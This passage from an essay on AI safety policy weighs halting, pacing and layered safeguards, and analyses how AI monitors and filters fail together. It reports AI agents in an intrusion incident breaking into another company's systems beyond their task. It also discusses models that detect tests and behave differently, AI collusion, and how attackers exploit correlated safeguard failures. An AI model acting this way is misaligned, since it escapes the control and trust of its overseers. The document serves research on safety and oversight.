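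Advocates of layered safeguards object to nonproliferation mainly because it creates a single point of failure. If safety depends on keeping a capability out of the wrong hands, one theft of a model's weights, or a discovery that makes powerful models cheap to train, could undo it. People who had relied on the restriction would then face the danger unprepared.

Biological weapons show how resilience could work instead. Someone who gets instructions from an AI system still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill to build a weapon. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

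Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet made it possible for malicious programs to spread by themselves, people improved operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report new ones, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, automated tools that search for software flaws at a scale no person could match. Fuzzers have been freely available for years, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But for a time during the transition to better security, 15-year-olds could bring down leading commercial websites.

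Many measures in the 2025 essay, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, should appeal to both sides of the dispute. Others force a choice between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition and open-weight releases would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the change could come too late.

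Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is mostly about restrictions on access, which differ from a halt on training. Part of it still applies, since a halt that failed could leave people unprepared. But governments could invest in resilience during a halt, and the argument doesn't show that they must choose between the two. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions place the burden on companies instead of on the malicious people who cause harm. This objection is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, where the company's own system would be doing the harm.

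In May 2026 they conceded that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, although they estimated that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They also admitted that the US government is not known for the kind of coordination that resilience requires. Opponents of a halt often doubt that governments could enforce one, but a plan that needs many agencies and industries to work well together would also be hard for governments to carry out.

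A second change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop increasingly capable successors. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their approach would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a discontinuity.

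Narayanan was not "particularly losing sleep over it" and presented the normal-technology view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Pachocki, by contrast, has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If Pachocki is right, the exception could cover the systems that most worry supporters of a halt.

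### What stopping would cost

Pachocki sees defense against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and Pachocki expects AI agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Defenders have little time to secure critical systems first, using the best available models. Later they will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent protections against new dangers, such as engineered pathogens. If careful developers stop while reckless ones continue, defenders may have weaker models than the attackers do.

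This is a good argument against a halt that binds only some developers. It is less persuasive against one that binds everybody, because no stronger attacking models would then be built. Today's models would still be dangerous, but defenders could use them too, and would have longer to repair the flaws they found. The argument also assumes that the defensive systems will be aligned. If developers can't ensure that, building stronger systems for defense could create the threat they are supposed to stop. Pachocki doesn't think the need for defense excuses recklessness, and calls the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd.

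A halt might also slow safety research. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was key to making early AI assistants. Developers could monitor a model's chain of thought because they had built models that reason in words. Researchers who had only older models to study might not have developed either method.

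But the history of chain-of-thought monitoring also supports the case for a halt. The method became possible as models grew more capable, but further gains in capability are now making it less reliable. More progress could produce a better safeguard or weaken the existing ones first.

Stopping would also delay or prevent the good that more capable AI could do. Pachocki hopes that aligned systems will advance science, develop new therapies and bring broad material abundance. Even if a halt eventually ends, people who are seriously ill now might not live to benefit from a therapy that arrives ten years later.

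In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want those benefits too, and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They see the choice as one between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, since a misaligned superintelligence would deliver no benefits at all. This answers the charge that they would give up the benefits forever, provided that their halt could really end, but people would still go without those benefits during the delay.

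Nobody knows how much people would lose if a halt delayed AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost when policies restrict AI. Their account of how technology spreads suggests that the loss might be fairly small at first, because organizations take a long time to build products around a new capability and change how they work. If so, many of the benefits of today's models are still to come, and people could still get them during a halt on training stronger ones. The loss would grow as the halt went on and people ran out of new uses for the models they had.

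### Why misuse is the easier test

Even if safeguards against misuse improved until experts needed months to get through them, that wouldn't show that developers could control a misaligned model. Misuse testers know what they are looking for, such as usable instructions for a weapon, and can time how long it takes to get them. Testing what a model would do on its own is harder, because the model may detect the test and behave differently.

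Success on one kind of behavior may also be weak evidence of success on another. According to Pachocki, the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did not try to manipulate people, but they did take actions outside their task and against the spirit of the values that OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Agents that were prepared to break into another company's systems could have passed a test of whether they would deceive a person.

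Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers knew which measurements they needed, whereas AI researchers would have to find evidence that cannot be faked by a model that recognizes when it is being tested.

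"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organizations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system is harder to catch, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. If both methods fail, protections outside the model remain, such as financial controls and human approval of important decisions.

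Layered safeguards depend on people deciding what a system can reach. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test, before any release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still able to pause some of its training and extend its monitoring afterwards, the kind of recovery layered safeguards are supposed to allow.

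## The case for slowing down under safety conditions

People who favor pacing think the choice between guardrails and a halt leaves out the speed of development. The same safeguards might be good enough for this year's models and too weak for next year's. Supporters of pacing would develop models only as fast as safeguards improve, and would stop if safeguards fell too far behind.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three "security factors" needed for developing AI safely. Safety progress is people's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is their ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is their ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company with excellent risk evaluation but no capability restraint would still build its next model even if it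 knew the model was dangerous.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity might realistically need to slow down to survive, and he writes that their position then amounts to "our plan is to die." Opponents can still doubt that restraint would work in practice, and Carlsmith thinks the practical questions are the hard ones.

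### How a conditional commitment works

AI companies have tried to combine the three factors in written commitments. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons can serve as an example of the four parts:

1. Threshold. The company names a dangerous capability in advance. Here it is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.
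2. Test. Staff or outside experts check whether a new model has the capability.
3. Safeguard. If it does, the company must have protections to match, such as filters that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against theft of the model's weights.
4. Duty to stop. If the protections aren't ready, the company stops training the model, or doesn't release it, until they are.

The test provides risk evaluation, the safeguard depends on safety progress, and the duty to stop is capability restraint.

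Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had all four parts. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

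Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and externally reviewed risk reports. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally, but will aim to meet it where it is confident that the relevant competitors are doing the same.

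Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It gave up an unconditional promise because it expected this problem, which it concedes had not yet arisen.

OpenAI moved toward stricter conditions in September, when it called for mandatory safety documentation. But its experience in August shows that a threshold for one model may do little to slow a company. On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to move the model into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. OpenAI gave its other models more computing power, which offset about 85% of the drop.

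### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Anthropic had dropped its promise because no company could slow the whole field alone. On July 28, 2026, industry employees described the same problem in the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement. So did Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

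In the open letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories warn that AI's growing role in AI research could make capabilities advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society "may need the option to buy time" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

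The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It also sets no threshold or speed limit, and commits no company to anything. Someone who wanted to halt development tomorrow could sign it, as could someone who expected never to need the tools, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for any particular slowdown. It is better evidence that people inside the companies think the ability to slow down is missing. Carlsmith calls creating that ability "building the brakes", and it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares ask of readers who remain unsure of their argument.

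Some supporters want more than the signatories requested. US congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, endorsed the letter but also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Next Web reported that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face intrusion. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

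Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outsiders ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

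Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

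Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models are capable of serious misbehavior, so researchers can learn from them. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

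Amodei's argument is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown now, but a weaker reason to have rejected one in 2023. That year's letter asked the labs to use the time to develop shared safety protocols and set up outside audits, which didn't require smarter models. More than three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world still lacked the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei's argument also assumes that lessons from today's models will hold for much stronger ones, which Irving and Yudkowsky doubt.

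On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, the law would cover companies at or near the frontier and require:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use
- tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release
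- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The thresholds would put into law the kind of duty to stop that Anthropic had removed from its own policy. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If Anthropic ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, he writes, "we would stop", but he gives no threshold or test for stopping.

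### Pachocki's safety bars

Pachocki reached a similar position at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He wants commitments like the two companies' frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until shared bars exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

A safety bar has to specify how much evidence is enough. Pachocki acknowledges that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. A very strict bar could therefore require evidence that researchers can't produce without the models it holds back.

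Pachocki proposes moving in steps, directing automated research toward alignment and building safety cases for successively more capable models. This could work if each generation is trustworthy enough to help assess the next. If it isn't, a strict safety standard becomes a halt, while a loose one improves the documentation but lets the race continue.

### Would a slowdown be slow enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September, he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50, but thought the only safe choice was to stop the car. After the second essay, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

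The waiting period changed his mind. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day period, during which it won't use a new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström supposes that six generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waiting periods would add 6 × 14 = 84 days.

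The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei hopes for. So Häggström's objection is much stronger against Anthropic's voluntary step than against the policy Amodei wants. But both totals are probably too high, because developers could keep using older models for the same research while they waited.

Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen that period. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. People who favor pacing think the safe speed of development depends on how far ahead developers can foresee its risks.

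### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

A company might cross a threshold for automated AI research, such as Anthropic's, without knowing it or without saying so. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also count a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress, plausibly because of automation, ran at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. That means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a measure of AI progress by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

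In August Anthropic publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version with Anthropic's permission and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

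In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. In its stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, as it wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

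When the range is 1.3 to 3, reasonable people can disagree about whether progress has passed a threshold of 2. The measurements may also get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Supporters of pacing can respond by setting lower thresholds and treating doubtful cases as if they had crossed them. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. A waiting period also depends less on the tests, since it applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone has shown the model to be dangerous. But a low threshold would also stop some harmless models, and companies under competitive pressure have a reason to decide that doubtful cases fall below the threshold.

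### Companies as their own judges

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company's history gives outsiders reason for doubt. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments when it rewrote the policy, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

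Embedded evaluators are Amodei's main answer, and METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much they can do. METR published its overall conclusions freely, even though they made the company's public statement in August look too reassuring. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, since the best evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show competitors how to do it, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

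Bank supervisors also see confidential records, but they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change course. An embedded evaluator without such backing can only report. Amodei's proposed law would fill part of this gap by letting government or licensed testers block a model. Anthropic likewise says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Karpf and the companies disagree less on this point than they seem to, although a company that helps write the rules can still weaken them. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

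### Rivals who don't wait

Competition threatens even a sincere commitment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Pachocki's essay illustrates the problem. OpenAI is directing its research toward AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, yet he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research.

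The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that slowing down without rivals would be unilateral disarmament in a world where cyberattacks are already common, and that a treaty wouldn't solve this problem. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since.

People who favor pacing mostly agree that one company can't do it alone, which is why Anthropic makes some of its commitments depend on competitors and Amodei wants legislation. A law could bind every American developer at once, so that none lost ground to another, but it wouldn't bind China. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a slowdown of a few months would use up part of that lead, and the year or two he hopes for could use up all of it. He would keep export controls on China to protect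 the lead while seeking an agreement, which raises the question of whether governments could verify one.

### What a slowdown could cost

Slowing down could also make things worse. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. A badly judged slowdown might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. And progress could build up unused during the delay, then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

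Pacing also requires more oversight than a simple stop. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that approved new models might need access to secret algorithms that participating countries would be reluctant to share.

He responds to these costs by distinguishing between developing tools for slowing down and using them. Having the tools would let governments wait for stronger evidence before accepting the costs of a slowdown, and he finds the case for developing them quite strong. Waiting is also risky, because the evidence might arrive too late to act on.

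The benefit of any delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident forced it to. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began moving over 100 more technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race this close. Security issues are relatively easy to count, but Anthropic has no comparable measure of how the delay has affected the next model's alignment.

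## Do safeguards fail independently of one another?

As Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques showed, layered safeguards protect far better if they fail independently. Suppose safeguard i misses a threat with probability p_i. If the safeguards are independent, meaning that a miss by one gives no information about whether the others will miss too, then the chance that all n of them miss is the product:

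p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

If three safeguards fail independently and each misses 10% of threats, only 0.1% of threats (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. A fourth such safeguard would reduce that to 0.01%.

The rule fails when one event can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, an input filter, an output filter and a monitor might all read their settings from the same file, and a mistake in that file could switch off all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

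### The beta factor

A simple way to allow for common causes is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that strike every other layer too. The whole system fails if the common cause occurs, or if all n layers happen to fail separately. The chance of that is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Three separate failures contribute 0.09^3, or about 0.07%. The total is 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% for independent layers, even though only one in ten of each layer's failures comes from the common cause.

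| Layers, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Adding layers beyond the third achieves almost nothing, but reducing β, the share of failures common to all layers, still helps. If β were 1%, about 0.2% of threats would get past all three layers in a three-layer system, and about 0.1% would get past all five in a five-layer system.

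These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured β for an AI company's safeguards. The model is also crude. It assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the manual for PTC's reliability software. A real common cause might defeat only three layers out of five.

Nuclear engineers look for common causes of failure in groups of components that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers prone to failing together. The components in a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An AI company's safeguards can be similar in all four respects. The company may build them from the same family of models, run them in the same data centers and have the same engineers maintain them. Competitive pressure could also lead the company to weaken several of them at once.

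### Some threats are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts, because some threats are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for software in 1985.

Suppose 90% of dangerous requests are easy to recognize, and each of three filters misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each filter misses 91% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of dangerous requests overall. If the filters failed independently, all three would miss 0.1^3, or 0.1%, of these requests. But even if the filters share no code and their mistakes are independent within each group, all three miss 0.91^3, or about 75%, of the hard requests, so about 7.5% of all dangerous requests get through.

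*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI that writes software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative if people deliberately choose methods with different weaknesses, in which case two checks can miss fewer flaws together than independent ones would.

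### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming. Several teams write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The calculations behind this method relied on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an anti-missile system, to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests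 to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates.

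As far as anyone could tell, the students made the same mistakes without copying from each other, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, for instance, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Experience didn't prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

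Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program and concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five agent systems running 23 different models were given the original specification, and each model was asked to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

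Using agents from different companies didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least one test. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. Many made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

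Redundancy still helped: when the researchers combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one terrible program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two decent programs can easily outvote it. Voting did little to correct shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, much as one would expect from the beta factor.

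### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai directly examined methods for aligning AI, which are very different from programs that launch interceptors. They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They then used the research literature and their own reasoning to judge which conditions threaten which techniques.

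The techniques are:

- learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers
- learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates them using written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
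- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then trains a stronger system on the result.

In the table below, ✗ means the condition threatens the technique, a dash means it doesn't, and a question mark means Dung and Mai found it unclear.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Checking is as hard as doing | Bad generalization |
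|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they share nearly all their failure modes, so a company that used all three would get much less protection than the product rule suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but companies are unlikely to adopt them because they are too expensive or reduce performance too much. Debate and representation engineering look like the best pair, because each mostly withstands what threatens the other.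 Bad generalization, in which a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations, threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis exploratory. A cross in the table records a judgment about what could go wrong, not how likely it is, and two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Some of the judgments are also unsettled. For example, the table does not mark iterated amplification as prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both. The comparison covers only methods that shape a model through its training or design, so it leaves out monitoring, which they consider promising partly because it works so differently.

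### Measured correlations

In 2026 several researchers measured how often AI safeguards fail together. They mostly report a correlation, φ, which is 0 when one safeguard's misses give no information about another's and 1 when the two miss exactly the same threats. If two safeguards each miss a share p of threats, the share that both miss is

p^2 + φp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and φ = 0, the result is 1%. With φ = 0.43 it is almost 5%.

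*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that safeguards can fail together. It tested four AI judges and a set of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. A safeguard should block 560 of them. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

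The fixed rules, by contrast, failed almost independently of the judges. They missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, so by the product rule, the rules and one of those judges should both have missed about 1.4%. The actual figure was 1.3%. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, the median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

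9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges would never bring the total above about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli measured reading comprehension, and people also disagree about some of the questions, so the 2.6 figure may not apply to spotting dangerous behavior, but it is close to Yang's.

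Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, attacked each one separately, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The best safeguard blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the correlations between the failures of any two safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

Some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards were in place. When the researchers attacked the model twice with no safeguards, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. By one estimate, this difference in difficulty explained 71% of the association between safeguards, and by another 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore couldn't show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond that. For a company relying on the stack, a harmful request does the same damage whether it succeeds because of a shared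 weakness or because it is hard to block. The distinction matters more for repairs, because replacing one safeguard with a different kind may not help with requests that are hard for all of them to block.

The experiment also showed that the number of layers can be a poor measure of protection. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful content, cut that to 3%. Another cut it only to 65% on its own, and the remaining five made no clear difference, so nearly all the protection came from one of the seven layers. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the combined layers let through more than tests of the individual layers had suggested. They also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, because any one layer could block a request. A company can't keep adding layers without losing many of the harmless uses it wants.

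The target was an old, weakly protected model, chosen because researchers can't measure how safeguards fail together if the safeguards rarely fail. The safeguards that leading companies use in 2026 may be better and less alike.

### Why an adversary is worse than chance

A miss rate is an average over some set of threats. Knight and Leveson drew their radar data at random, and nobody adapted the dangerous actions in Yang's study to get past the safeguards. An attacker instead wants the particular conditions that every layer misses, and can use them repeatedly after finding them.

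Suppose an attacker guesses blindly, trying new requests that each have the same chance of getting past all three layers. If the layers are independent and that chance is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 690 attempts to have an even chance of success. With the beta factor from the earlier example, the chance per attempt rises to 1.07%, and about 64 attempts are enough. If a monitor closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time in the first case and 19% in the second. A skilled attacker would do better, because each refusal gives a clue about what to try next.

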